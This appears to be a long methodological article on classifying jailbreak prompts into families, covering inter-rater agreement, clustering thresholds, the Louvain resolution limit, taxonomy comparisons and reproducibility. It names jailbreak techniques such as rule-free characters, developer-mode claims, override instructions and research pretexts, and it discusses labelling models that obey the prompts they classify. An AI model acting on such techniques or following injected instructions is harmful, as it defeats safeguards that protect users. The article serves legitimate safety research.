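
| Category | Plain requests (of 125) | Kappa among models | Experts agree with each other | Models match the experts' agreed label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keylogging | 5 | 0.80 | 100% | 100% |
| Password cracking | 1 | 0.80 | 95.2% | 100% |
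| Malware | 71 | 0.37 | 55.6% | 88.0% |
| Social engineering | 11 | 0.60 | 29.5% | 38.5% |
| Exploit kit delivery | 3 | 0.48 | 86.7% | 35.9% |
| USB-based attack | 2 | 0.65 | 97.2% | 0% |

Social engineering seems to be poorly defined, as even the experts rarely agreed about it. The results for USB-based attacks are more worrying, because the models agreed with one another reasonably well and the experts almost perfectly, yet the models and the experts never gave the same answer. Either the models shared a mistake or the experts understood the category differently, and the models' kappa does not reveal the problem. Because of the way labels were inherited, two wrong decisions in this category would mislabel 1,824 jailbreak prompts.

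The perfect scores are weak evidence for the same reason. The password cracking row includes an agreement rate of 95.2%, which requires at least 21 prompts, but the category seems to contain only one plain request. If so, the audited prompts in that row are all versions of the same request, and the models' 100% reflects one correct decision. The sample size is also in doubt. If each row of the audit uses one set of prompts throughout, nine of the categories need at least 322 prompts in total to produce the published percentages.

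### Naming techniques

Unlike these two studies, Giarrusso and colleagues asked a model to recognise techniques. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 91 of the Italian conversations their students had produced, including only successful jailbreaks and excluding attacks on the system's hidden instructions. They ran two tests, each with and without their taxonomy in GPT-5's instructions.

In one test, GPT-5 saw only the user's messages and had to decide whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It detected 65.9% of the attempts without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. The taxonomy helped in 13 conversations and hurt in two, while 18 attempts went undetected both times. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance. However, all 91 conversations were jailbreaks, so a model that always answered "jailbreak" would have scored 100%. Without ordinary conversations for comparison, the test can't show whether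 the long list of attack techniques made GPT-5 better at spotting attacks or just more likely to answer "jailbreak".

In the other test, GPT-5 had to name the techniques, and it did much worse. The researchers measured recall, the share of the human labels that the model also found.

| Level of the taxonomy | Recall without taxonomy | Recall with taxonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven families | 0.22 | 0.26 |
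| Techniques | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Sub-techniques | 0.17 | 0.23 |

GPT-5 missed about three quarters of the family labels even when given the full list. Without the list, it answered in its own words and the researchers matched those answers to the nearest category, so the small improvement with the list may come partly from having the category names available.

The instructions probably account for some of the low recall. GPT-5 had to identify techniques that had worked and were likely to make the assistant comply in its next reply. The human annotators recorded the techniques in the whole conversation, whether or not they contributed to the final success. A model that named the one decisive technique in a conversation with three labels would have a recall of a third. The human labels also have no agreement score, so their reliability is uncertain. Recall doesn't penalise wrong labels, so these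 figures don't show how many of the techniques GPT-5 reported weren't there.

This is a direct test of the task, and its results are far below the agreement that models reach on whether a prompt asks for code. But one test isn't enough to conclude that models can't name techniques.

The task may be easier when the model labels sentences instead of whole prompts. In *JailbreakLens*, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 classify each sentence by its function in the prompt. They first split each template at line ends and at phrases such as "for example". GPT-4 then received definitions and examples of eight functions and chose one for each sentence. A program joined neighbouring sentences with the same function into components, so one misclassified sentence in the middle of a character description would split the description into three pieces.

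A person can easily check sentence labels because each one refers to a particular piece of text, but the labels don't identify the technique. In the researchers' hand coding, sentences describing the character or model make up 39% of role-play prompts and 38% of prompts that claim a superior model. Even if GPT-4 labelled every sentence correctly, the proportions would barely distinguish these two techniques. They would more clearly distinguish program execution, where such descriptions make up only 18% of the sentences and instructions about the task make up 45%.

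Some functions also depend on purpose, so a model labelling them has to judge intention, as a human coder does. Feng and colleagues separate a sentence that specifies the format of the answer from one that forbids certain content, such as apologies, because they see the second as a way to exploit a model's habit of following instructions.

### Models that share mistakes

A majority vote protects against errors only if the models make different ones. Suppose five models each misclassify 10% of prompts in a choice between two categories. If their errors are independent, at least three of them will be wrong together on about 0.9% of prompts. If they all fail on the same prompts, the majority will be wrong on 10%, even though the models agree on every prompt.

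*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* used models from different companies to reduce this risk. It also reports that agreement was no higher between the two models specialised in coding than between other pairs. That is mildly reassuring, but common training data would also produce high agreement between models from different companies. All five models also read the same definitions and the same eight examples, so a misleading example could have pushed every vote in the same direction. The study had no human labels that could reveal this.

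The six models that Hossain and colleagues used were less varied than their number might suggest, because two were built on the same Llama 3.1 base model and two came from the company Mistral. The published vote counts appear to show how often each model chose the winning label. On that reading, both Mistral models chose it for all 11 social engineering requests, while the two Llama-based models chose it for two and four. Related models seem to have voted alike, and counting them separately gave some judgements double weight. The sixth vote was worth less because it came from a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, compared with seven or eight billion for the others. That model chose the winning label for only 54% of the records.

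Using unrelated models helps reduce shared errors, as does varying the examples and the order of the categories from one model to the next. The only way to test for shared errors is to compare the models' labels with those of people who haven't seen the models' answers. These comparisons need to include prompts on which the models were unanimous, because an error that every model makes won't appear among the split votes. Teams are often tempted to send people only the split votes, since these look like the difficult cases.

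### Models that refuse or obey the prompt

A labelling model may refuse to classify a jailbreak prompt, because it has been trained to decline harmful requests and every prompt with a payload contains one. Trying again with the same wording helps after a network failure, but usually not after a refusal. The missing labels concentrate in subjects the model has learned to avoid, so if a team drops those prompts, its families will seem to contain less of the most harmful material than they do.

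If the model is labelling techniques, the simplest remedy is again to replace the payload with a placeholder. Where the story itself is the request, a team can state in its instructions that the task is classification for safety research, as was done for the malicious-code prompts, or use a model with less safety training. The team should record refusals separately from technical errors and have people label any prompts that remain unlabelled.

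The labelling model can also fail in the opposite way, by following the prompt instead of labelling it. Given prompt D, with its character and its claim about developer mode, the model might start playing the character. If the only valid answers are the names on the list, a program can easily catch this failure by rejecting anything else. A prompt can also influence which label the model chooses. The model may treat the research pretext in prompt E as an honest explanation where a human coder would see a technique, and the program won't catch this because the answer is still a name on the list.

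Classifying only the plain request, as Hossain and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem, but then the label can't describe the technique. When the model has to read the template, researchers can mark clearly where the quoted text begins and ends and repeat the classification task after it. The instructions for the malicious-code prompts put the text to classify last, without repeating the task after it. This probably did little harm with short, direct requests, but it would be riskier with a 500-word role-play template. Asking the model for the passage that supports each label, as Damianakis and Psounis did, lets a person check the label against the text.

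Researchers can also directly measure how often a model obeys instructions in the prompts it labels. They can take prompts whose categories are known, add a sentence telling the model to answer with a particular wrong category, and count how often it does. Comparing these labels with the model's labels for the same prompts without the added sentence would separate obedience from ordinary mistakes.

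## Why do studies report anything from three families to thousands?

Published counts run from three types of jailbreak prompt to 5,688 clusters of techniques. The table shows what six studies grouped, and how.

| Study | What it groups | What members share | Labels | Number of groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | 78 prompts | Intention and technique | As many as apply | 3 types, 10 patterns |
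| Yu and colleagues | 448 prompts | Technique | One per prompt, with a category for combinations | 5 categories, 10 patterns |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | 1,364 conversations | Mechanism | As many as apply | 7 families, about 30 techniques, some sub-techniques |
| *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | Known kinds of attack | Mechanism | One per attack | 4 families, 8 categories, 17 leaves |
| Shen and colleagues | 1,405 prompts | Wording | One per prompt | 131 communities |
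| *WILDTEAMING at Scale* | 105,438 mentions of techniques | Similar definitions | One per mention, so several per prompt | 5,688 clusters |

These counts measure different things, and splitting or merging groups wouldn't turn one into another. Shen's 131 communities, for example, are groups that community detection found in a network of similarly worded prompts, not subdivisions of Yu's five categories. The community that Shen and colleagues call "Advanced" combines at least four techniques: its prompts tell the model to ignore earlier instructions, claim that a developer mode is on, deceive it about events after its training, and tell it to make up answers when it has none. Conversely, the prompts that users would call DAN form several families when sorted by wording, since "dan" is among the ten most characteristic keywords of four of the 11 largest communities.

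*WILDTEAMING at Scale* allows a fairly direct comparison because it also extracted techniques from 666 prompts in an earlier version of Shen's collection. It found 510 clusters, almost four times as many families from fewer than half as many prompts, mainly because each prompt contributed between six and seven mentions.

### Where the threshold goes

Shen and colleagues linked two prompts if their edit-distance similarity was above 0.5, a threshold they chose empirically. A common way to calculate this similarity is to divide the edit distance by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1. Prompts in the "Basic" community, which contains the original DAN, average 426 tokens, and those in "Advanced" average 934. If someone turned an average-length "Basic" prompt into an average-length "Advanced" one only by adding text, the similarity would be about 426/934, or 0.46, and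 the two would not be linked. Some programs divide by the combined length instead, which gives 0.63 and a link, so the choice of formula can decide whether an expanded copy belongs to the same family as its source.

A very low similarity threshold would join nearly all the prompts into one large network, while a threshold close to 1 would link only near-identical copies. As the threshold increases, the number of groups rises if a prompt without links counts as a group of one. If the researchers leave such prompts out, the number can rise and then fall as small groups break up into single prompts. A count of families is therefore hard to interpret without the number of prompts that belong to none.

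The threshold of 0.75 for merging definitions in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* has the same kind of influence, but how similar two definitions must be to reach it depends on the encoder. Some encoders give even unrelated texts a fairly high score, so the same threshold could produce far fewer clusters with one encoder than with another.

### The resolution limit

After linking the prompts, Shen and colleagues used the Louvain algorithm, a method of community detection that looks for groups with high modularity. Modularity is a score of how many more links fall inside the groups than chance would put there. Let L be the number of links in the whole network and l the number inside one group. Let d be the total number of links that the group's members have, counting a link twice if both of its ends are in the group. Then

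modularity = sum over all groups of [l/L − (d/2L)²]

The first term is the group's actual share of the links, and the second is the share expected if the links fell at random. Now suppose that two groups, with totals d₁ and d₂, have m links between them. Merging them adds m/L to the first terms. It also replaces d₁² + d₂² with (d₁ + d₂)² in the second, which adds 2d₁d₂. The overall change is

change in modularity = m/L − d₁d₂/(2L²)

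Merging therefore raises the score whenever m is greater than d₁d₂/(2L), the number of links expected between the two groups by chance. In a large network, this number is less than one for two small groups, so a single link is enough to merge them. If the groups are the same size, a single link is enough when d is below √(2L). Since d is about twice l, each group needs roughly √(L/2) internal links to stay separate. The physicists Santo Fortunato and Marc Barthélemy described this "resolution limit" in 2007. The limit depends on the size of the whole network, no matter how distinct the two groups are.

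Suppose a network of 1,405 prompts has 4,500 links, which is less than 0.5% of the possible pairs. The limit is then √(4,500/2), or about 47 links. Ten prompts that all resemble one another have 45 links among them, so two templates with ten near-copies each would merge if one copy of the first resembled one copy of the second. Groups of 11 have 55 links each and would stay separate. The estimate doesn't depend much on the number of links. If the network had 2,000 links, the largest groups to merge this way would have eight prompts, and if it had 10,000, they would have 12. Shen and colleagues also weight links by similarity, which would change these figures somewhat.

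Most of Shen's communities are smaller than this, probably because most have no links to other groups. If m is zero, merging two groups always lowers the score, however small they are. The limit matters more for a small group with a few links to a large one. Suppose the same network of 4,500 links contains a new variant with five near-identical versions and an established family of 50. Eight of the 250 possible links between them would be enough for the family to absorb the variant. Someone studying how DAN changed over time would want to keep that variant separate.

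Researchers can adjust this with a resolution parameter, a number that multiplies the second term of the formula. Values above 1 favour smaller groups. But a value of 3 would still merge two groups of seven with one link between them, and it would cut a group of 60 near-identical prompts in half. No single value suits a collection that has both very large and very small families, as collections of jailbreak prompts tend to, which is a good reason to look for groups at several levels of detail, as Liu and Barahona do.

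### More prompts, more families

The number of clusters in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* also depends on how many prompts the researchers examined.

| Source of prompts | Prompts | Mentions of techniques | Clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety-Tuned LLaMAs (mainly plain requests) | 500 | 911 | 66 |
| Shen's earlier collection | 666 | 4,378 | 510 |
| TrustLLM (a safety benchmark) | 1,400 | 4,531 | 280 |
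| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 7,873 | 43,220 | 2,526 |
| WildChat | 8,981 | 62,218 | 3,903 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat together | 16,854 | 105,438 | 5,688 |

WildChat alone has one cluster for every 16 mentions. LMSYS-Chat-1M adds 1,785 clusters, one for every 24 extra mentions. New clusters were appearing more slowly, but the count was far from levelling off. The total of 5,688 is a poor measure of how many techniques exist, because a larger sample would almost certainly have produced a higher total.

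The number of clusters depends on how varied the prompts are as well as how many there are. The TrustLLM sample has slightly more mentions than Shen's earlier collection but only 55% as many clusters, probably because its prompts are more alike. Some clusters may also come from labelling errors, since even 500 mainly plain requests produced 66 clusters. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species, and often compare sites by drawing the same number of specimens from each. Researchers could compare two collections of jailbreak prompts in the same way, using equal-sized samples and the same processing settings.

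Hand-made lists don't grow this way. Yu and colleagues had nearly six times as many prompts as Liu and colleagues, but both teams ended up with ten patterns. People who write a codebook tend to merge categories until the list is short enough to use. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) make this an explicit rule for the taxonomy behind the MLCommons benchmark. They stop revising only when the tree is a manageable size, without too many levels or dozens of leaves side by side. If an attack doesn't fit the tree, they look for others that use the same trick before giving it a permanent branch. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, by contrast, one oddly worded definition can form a cluster by itself. The gap between 17 and 5,688 partly reflects different decisions about whether a technique seen once should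 get its own entry.

The number of families also depends on which level of a taxonomy a study counts. The MLCommons tree has four, eight or 17 groups depending on the level, and all three counts describe the same attacks. Giarrusso and colleagues list framing a request as a game as a sub-technique of harmless-looking context, which in turn belongs to impersonation and fiction. Anyone comparing two taxonomies has to decide which levels correspond, even when both use a word such as "family".

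### One leaf per attack

The four families in the MLCommons tree are:

- Perturbation changes the surface of a request but keeps its meaning, for example through misspellings or paraphrase.
- Encoding abuse hides the request in another representation, such as a code or a structured data format.
- Overt carriers openly try to displace the rules, through override instructions, personas or ready-made templates.
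- Composition and ordering relies on how the parts of a prompt fit together, such as a harmless scenario followed by a harmful request.

Maple and colleagues assign each attack to exactly one leaf, according to its dominant mechanism. They guide this choice with an "axis sentence" for every branching point, which states the one criterion that separates its branches. Each leaf has a definition, cues for including or excluding an attack, and at least one real example. If an attack seems to fit two leaves or none, they first tighten the definitions. They split or merge leaves only if that fails, and then place every attack again to check that the change hasn't disrupted the other placements.

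The main benefit is that each attack is counted once, so shares add up to 100% and a common combination doesn't inflate two categories. The team can also add new leaves in later releases without moving older attacks, which makes results easier to compare over time. Maple and colleagues assess eight earlier frameworks against six requirements, including the one-leaf rule, and find that only their own taxonomy meets all six. But they wrote the requirements for their own benchmark, and a multi-label scheme fails the one-leaf rule by design.

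The rule works less well for combined prompts. Prompt D's character and its claim about developer mode probably both belong under overt carriers, so the family is clear, but someone still has to decide which one dominates before assigning D to a leaf. If D also put its request in code, even the family would be uncertain. Maple and colleagues want membership to depend only on a prompt's observable properties. A character and a code are observable, but deciding which does more to get past the safeguards requires a judgement about the model. The current taxonomy excludes prompts with no clearly dominant mechanism, which could be a great many of the prompts that users write, since users often combine techniques.

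This is less of a problem for the benchmark, because it classifies reusable kinds of attack rather than prompts found online. It starts from 264 plain requests and transforms them using 12 attacks that its makers have already classified. Each finished prompt goes in the same leaf as the attack that produced it, so nobody has to work out which technique dominates. The benchmark's rule may work badly for prompts collected online.

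Giarrusso and colleagues' multi-label data show how much a technique's count could depend on whether coders give each conversation one label or several. Their students used harmless-looking context, such as a research pretext, alone in 51 conversations and with other techniques in another 240. Multi-label coding counts all 291, or 21% of conversations. If coders labelled only the dominant technique, the count could be anything from 51 to 291, or 4% to 21%, depending on how they judged the combinations. But multi-label coding gives a passing mention as much weight as a technique used throughout the conversation. A team could largely avoid both problems by recording every technique and marking one as dominant where coders can tell, so that readers could calculate both figures.

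### Matching one list against another

Giarrusso and colleagues note which of their categories correspond to earlier ones, so their taxonomy can be used to roughly match categories across lists. The table uses these notes where they exist, and otherwise relies on the categories' definitions.

| Technique | Liu and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
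| A character without rules | Pretending | Role play or virtual AI simulation | Impersonation and fiction |
| A research pretext | Pretending | Disguised intent | Impersonation and fiction |
| A claim about developer mode | Privilege escalation | Virtual AI simulation | Privilege escalation |
| Making the model take responsibility | Pretending | No pattern | Conflicting goals |
| A change of language | Attention shifting | Structured response | Encoding and obfuscation |

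All three lists have an obvious place for role play, but they differ more on other techniques. The MLCommons tree places harmless framing under composition and ordering, so it would probably separate a research pretext from role play, as Yu and colleagues do.

Moving one technique from one family to another can change the results considerably. At least 56 of Liu's 78 prompts combine assumed responsibility with character role play, and Liu classifies both as pretending. Giarrusso and colleagues put assumed responsibility under conflicting goals, so in their scheme the same prompts would each belong to two families, and the collection would seem to contain many more combinations.

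The correspondences aren't reliable enough for automatic conversion, either. Giarrusso and colleagues match Yu's superior mode to role play, but their own definitions put claims about developer mode under privilege escalation. Converting Yu's label for such a claim would therefore give a different family from rereading the prompt. Two of their attributions also seem mistaken. They credit attention shifting to Yu and colleagues, but it is one of Liu's three types. They also credit Liu and colleagues with a category for character-level encoding, which isn't among Liu's ten patterns.

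Studies that report the same number of families can also differ in what those families are. Liu and Yu each list ten patterns, but only about six match: role play, research, translation, text continuation, program execution and a superior model. Liu's list also includes logical reasoning and assumed responsibility, for instance, while Yu's includes joking pretexts and an "opposite mode", in which the model gives a second answer that contradicts its normal one.

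### Choosing how finely to divide

To trace copies, researchers need groups that are narrow enough to separate different templates but loose enough to keep edited versions of the same template together. Shen's communities are about the right size. The first "Basic" prompt in the collection appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other subreddits and Discord about a month later. The "Anarchy" community took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and comments on Discord suggest that its users were deliberately keeping the prompts off public platforms. A category such as role play couldn't reveal either path, because two people can think of role play independently.

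A detector's training examples and its labels need different levels of detail. Thousands of fine clusters are useful for choosing varied examples, and it does little harm if a few of them are nearly the same. They would make poor labels, because many clusters would have too few examples to learn from. It would be more realistic for the detector to predict a handful of broad families, or only whether a prompt is a jailbreak. Keeping each group of near-copies entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data also prevents the detector from scoring well just by recognising a template it has already seen.

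Reports on coverage need a fixed list that is short enough to check, and they need to state which level of the taxonomy they are counting. The MLCommons benchmark covers all eight categories, but it has only 12 attacks, each assigned to one leaf, so it can cover at most 12 of the 17 leaves, or 71%. The published results leave out one attack because of a problem with the automatic evaluator, which lowers the maximum to 11 leaves, or 65%. If a later version of the taxonomy added three leaves, the same 12 attacks would cover at most 60% of the 20 leaves.

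## Would another team find the same families?

A set of families can be unreliable in three ways. Someone who runs the same code on the same prompts may get different groups, because the program makes random choices or because a model it relies on has changed. The groups may be repeatable but sensitive to small changes in settings, such as raising a threshold from 0.5 to 0.55. Or they may be repeatable and stable but specific to one team and one collection, so that other coders, or the same coders with newer prompts, would arrive at a different scheme.

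### Comparing two groupings

Kappa requires coders to use the same categories, but groups that a program computes have no names. The adjusted Rand index can compare groupings without names because it depends only on which pairs of prompts each grouping puts together.

The six invented prompts form 15 pairs. Suppose one team groups them by wording and joins only A and B, the near-copies. Another team groups them by character and joins A, B, C and D, which all use a character without rules. E and F each stay alone in both groupings.

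| | Together by character | Apart by character |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Together by wording | 1 pair (A and B) | 0 pairs |
| Apart by wording | 5 pairs | 9 pairs |

The groupings agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, or 0.67. This is the plain Rand index, and it is too generous. When most families are small, most pairs are apart in any grouping, so two unrelated groupings will agree about them. The adjusted version corrects for this:

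adjusted index = (shared pairs − expected shared pairs) / (average pairs − expected shared pairs)

The two groupings have one shared pair, meaning two prompts that both groupings put together. The wording grouping puts one pair together and the character grouping puts six together, so the average is 3.5. If prompts were assigned at random to groups of the same sizes, the expected number of shared pairs would be 1 × 6 / 15 = 0.4. The adjusted index is therefore (1 − 0.4) / (3.5 − 0.4), or about 0.19, on a scale where identical groupings score 1 and random ones score about 0.

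The correction makes an even bigger difference if a third team groups by request and joins only E and F. That grouping joins none of the pairs that the wording grouping joins. The two still agree on 13 of 15 pairs, or 0.87, but the adjusted index is −0.07.

A low score doesn't always mean that two groupings conflict. The wording grouping fits inside the character grouping, since A and B stay together in both, and the teams differ only in how finely they divided the prompts. The score can also be high when many prompts have moved to a different family. A family of 50 prompts contains 1,225 pairs, while ten families of five contain 100 pairs in total. If a second run kept the large family and shuffled the other 50 prompts at random among the ten small ones, the index would still be about 0.9. Anyone interested in rare techniques needs to look at each family separately.

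Like Cohen's kappa, the index requires each prompt to be in only one group, so a team that gives prompts several labels has to compare the labels one at a time or treat each combination of labels as a group.

### Random choices in the program

The Louvain algorithm, which Shen and colleagues used, starts with every prompt in its own group. It goes through the prompts one by one and moves each into a neighbouring group if that raises modularity. When no single move raises it further, the algorithm treats each group as one point and starts again. Early moves affect which later moves raise modularity, so the result can depend on the order of the prompts. Many programs shuffle that order using a random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices.

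Suppose a jailbreak template has gone through five versions, and each is similar enough to be linked only to the one before and the one after. Modularity is highest when two versions are in one group and three in the other, but it is 0.22 whether version 3 joins the older pair or the newer pair, so the program has to break the tie. The adjusted index between the two results is only 0.17, although a single prompt has moved. Exact ties are rare when links have different weights, but near-ties should be common among prompts that users have revised step by step.

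Louvain can also produce a "family" whose halves have no link between them, because the prompt that held them together can move to another group. Vincent Traag, Ludo Waltman and Nees Jan van Eck published the Leiden algorithm in 2019 to fix this. In their tests on various networks, up to 16% of Louvain's groups were disconnected and up to 25% were badly connected. Leiden guarantees connected groups, but it also makes random choices, so a team that switches to it still has to test several seeds.

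Shen and colleagues compared four algorithms on the same network of 1,405 prompts. The algorithms produced between 127 and 140 communities, and the team chose Louvain, which gave 131, because it had the highest modularity. Similar counts don't show that the groups had the same members. The counts could also hardly have differed much, because algorithms of this kind don't normally join prompts that no chain of links connects. Each separate piece of the network is therefore at least one community under all four. If there are more than 100 such pieces, most of the agreement comes from the threshold for linking prompts. The algorithms can differ only in how they divide the larger pieces, which probably contain the much-copied DAN variants that people most want to sort.

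Modularity was also close, at 0.851 for Louvain and 0.845 for the runner-up, so it is a weak reason to prefer Louvain's grouping. The adjusted index between the four results would have shown whether the choice mattered.

### Models that change or disappear

Researchers can keep a downloaded encoder and run it again years later, but a company may change or withdraw a language model that it hosts. Nobody can then repeat the labelling exactly, even with the original instructions.

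A model can change a lot while keeping the same name. Shen and colleagues tested the collected jailbreak prompts on the March, June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. The March and June versions behaved similarly, but the November version refused most of the prompts, even when the researchers replaced the forbidden question with a harmless one, such as what 1 + 1 is. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard.

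They were testing the model's defences, not using it to label prompts. But a team that had labelled these prompts with GPT-3.5 in June could easily have received refusals in November, mostly for the best-known templates. Recording the exact version at least lets readers see why two runs differ. Saving the model's raw answers is more useful, because other people can then repeat every later step without the model.

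A newer model's families may also match earlier work because its training data may include the published taxonomies and the papers that explain them. If it sorts a set of prompts into role play and privilege escalation, it may be partly reproducing those published categories instead of deriving them from the prompts.

### Different teams, same prompts

Human coders have the same problem. Liu and colleagues started from an online guide, and later teams could read their work. A proper replication would give the prompts to people who haven't seen the earlier categories and let them write their own codebook. Reapplying an existing codebook is an easier test because the second team doesn't have to identify the techniques itself.

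In principle, somebody could compare four existing sets of families on many of the same prompts. Liu and colleagues took 78 prompts from the website Jailbreak Chat as of 27 April 2023 and coded them by hand for technique. Shen and colleagues collected 78 from the same site three days later, and grouped them by edit distance as part of a larger collection. These are very probably the same prompts, or nearly so. Yu and colleagues also drew on the site, and *WILDTEAMING at Scale* describes techniques that GPT-4 extracted from an early version of Shen's collection.

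The adjusted index alone would understate how well the two methods agree. Liu's broad types would be nearly useless for this comparison, because almost every prompt counts as pretending. With the ten patterns, the index would probably still be low, since groups based on wording are much narrower than techniques. A fairer test is whether the narrow groups fit inside the broad ones. If nearly all the prompts in a community share the same patterns, the two methods are compatible, and the community is a finer division. If the prompts have unrelated patterns, either the coders were inconsistent or users had put new techniques into old text.

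If another team found similar families in the same 78 prompts, that would be little evidence that the families fit prompts from elsewhere. The prompts all came from one website, Jailbreak Chat, at one time, and its contributors could copy from one another.

### Shen's collection, a few months apart

Shen and colleagues published their study in two versions, which allow a rough test with new data. The first covers prompts up to May 2023 and the second up to December 2023. Both use the same similarity measure, threshold and algorithm, so the main difference is the prompts.

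| | First version | Later version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak prompts | 666 | 1,405 |
| Communities | 74 | 131 |
| Prompts per community | 9.0 | 10.7 |
| Communities examined in detail | 8 | 11 |
| Average length of "Basic" prompts | 415 tokens | 426 tokens |
| Average length of "Advanced" prompts | 923 tokens | 934 tokens |

The later version keeps all eight names from the first (Basic, Advanced, Start Prompt, Toxic, Opposite, Anarchy, Guidelines and Virtualization) and adds Exception, Narrative and Fictional, making 11. The average lengths of Basic and Advanced prompts barely changed, which suggests that the core of each group remained.

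This is decent evidence that the large families weren't an accident of one download. But the later collection presumably includes most of the earlier one, so the same near-copies would tend to form the same groups again. The researchers also chose the names after reading the prompts and would naturally reuse a name for a group that looked familiar, so a community could keep its name even if it lost half its members. To check whether the groups kept the same members, someone would have to calculate the adjusted index using only the prompts in both versions.

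Adding new prompts can change how old ones are grouped, even if the settings stay the same. If a user combines two templates, the resulting prompt may be similar enough to both to link two communities that had been separate. The extra 739 prompts raised the number of communities by 57, or one for every 13 prompts. This is a net change, so some old communities may have merged while new ones formed.

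The researchers' conclusions about the families changed more than the names did. In the first version, they reported a shift from public platforms to private ones, especially Discord, and found Anarchy prompts only there. In the later version, the same team used the same method with seven more months of data. They also found Anarchy prompts on Reddit, and the main shift they reported was from online communities to websites that collect prompts. Both accounts may be correct for their periods. Anarchy prompts first appeared in April 2023, so a collection that ended in May couldn't have shown a move that took until August.

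### What the studies make available

To repeat a grouping, another team needs the texts, the rules or code, and a record of the choices made along the way. Studies tend to publish the texts and final categories more often than those choices.

| Study | What another team can use | Missing from the paper's account of the grouping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | The 78 prompts, short definitions of the patterns, longer explanations on a website | Each coder's labels before the consensus |
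| Yu and colleagues | The 448 prompts, five categories and ten patterns | Each coder's labels, and whether kappa refers to categories or patterns |
| Shen and colleagues | Prompts and code, the threshold, the name of the algorithm | The random seed |
| *WILDTEAMING at Scale* | Public source conversations, the starting list, the threshold | How definitions join a cluster |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | A taxonomy with three levels | How many people annotated, and how they settled disagreements |
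| *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | The taxonomy and placement rules | Which attacks the benchmark uses, and where each one belongs |

A catalogue entry by Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), *Jailbreak Prompts and Malicious Queries*, describes the 448 prompts alongside 161 malicious queries, so a second team could try to recode the prompts. But if its labels differed from the published categories, it couldn't tell whether the original coders had also disagreed on those prompts. The team could check this if it had each coder's labels, which for 448 prompts and two coders would fit in a three-column spreadsheet.

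Shen and colleagues had less to add, because a seed is a single number. However, a seed guarantees the same result only with the same software version and the same order of prompts. Publishing each prompt's final group would be better, because readers could then compare a new run with the original even if they couldn't reproduce it exactly.

### Should the prompts be public?

According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, MLCommons publishes the taxonomy, the scoring rules and the overall results, but deliberately withholds the attack prompts, the code that generates them and the list of attacks in each category. It keeps the full evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. So far, a member organisation has reviewed the attack implementations.

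There are two main arguments for this policy. Publishing working prompts and reusable templates would make misuse easier, especially of models that anyone can download, since their developers can't patch every copy. Developers could also train their systems on the published prompts, and those systems could then score well without being safer in general. MLCommons treats publication as irreversible and bases its decisions on the worst realistic harm, not the typical one.

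The concern about training seems the stronger one. MLCommons takes its attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a determined attacker could already find many of the ideas. Keeping the prompts secret still denies attackers a tested, ready-to-use collection, but it protects the benchmark more directly, because a test loses much of its value once developers can train on its prompts.

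But the policy prevents outsiders from checking the classification. They can't see which leaves the benchmark's 12 attacks were assigned to, or judge whether another reader would have chosen the same leaves. Controlled review can provide that check only if the reviewers are independent. The benchmark report recommends independent review over relying on a developer's own word, and a check by a consortium member doesn't fully meet that standard.

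Much of the taxonomy can be tested without releasing anything dangerous. The benchmark report describes the placement rules as deterministic, so two outside coders who applied them to attacks from published papers should always agree. Reporting how often they do would test that claim. Authorised reviewers could also place the 12 secret attacks without seeing the official answers, and publish only the number of matches. With only 12 attacks, one disagreement would change the agreement rate by about eight percentage points, but the result would still be informative.

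Teams have less reason to withhold prompts that users have already posted in public. Removing usernames and restricting downloads to researchers may still be sensible. If a team can't share the texts at all, it can publish an identifier and a family for each prompt, so that anyone with access to the original source can rebuild the comparison.

### A short stability test

A team could test its families in roughly this order, and stop to investigate whenever a step gives a poor result:

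1. Save the prompts, code, software versions, model answers and final groups. Run everything again with the same seed and confirm that the groups are identical.
2. Run the grouping with 100 different seeds and shuffle the prompts each time. Report the median and the lowest adjusted Rand index, not just the range in the number of families.
3. Change one setting at a time, such as the similarity threshold, the encoder or the labelling instructions. Choose the alternatives before looking at the results.
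4. Leave out a random tenth of the prompts, group the rest again, and compare only the prompts that are in both runs. Repeat this perhaps 50 times.
5. For each original family, find the closest family in every run from steps 2 to 4. Divide the number of prompts they share by the number in either one. The family of A and B scores 1 if it comes back unchanged and 0.5 if it returns with C and D added.
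6. Give the codebook to coders from outside the team and calculate kappa. Separately, ask people who haven't seen the codebook to sort the same prompts and write their own.
7. Collect prompts from a later period or another platform and apply the original scheme without changing it. Count how many prompts fit no family and how many fit several, and only then revise the categories.

Steps 1 to 5 take little work for methods that run on a computer, though the team has to pay fees for hosted models. Step 6 takes the most work, but it doesn't need the whole collection. A few hundred prompts would be enough if the team samples the small families more heavily, since a random sample might contain only one or two examples of each.
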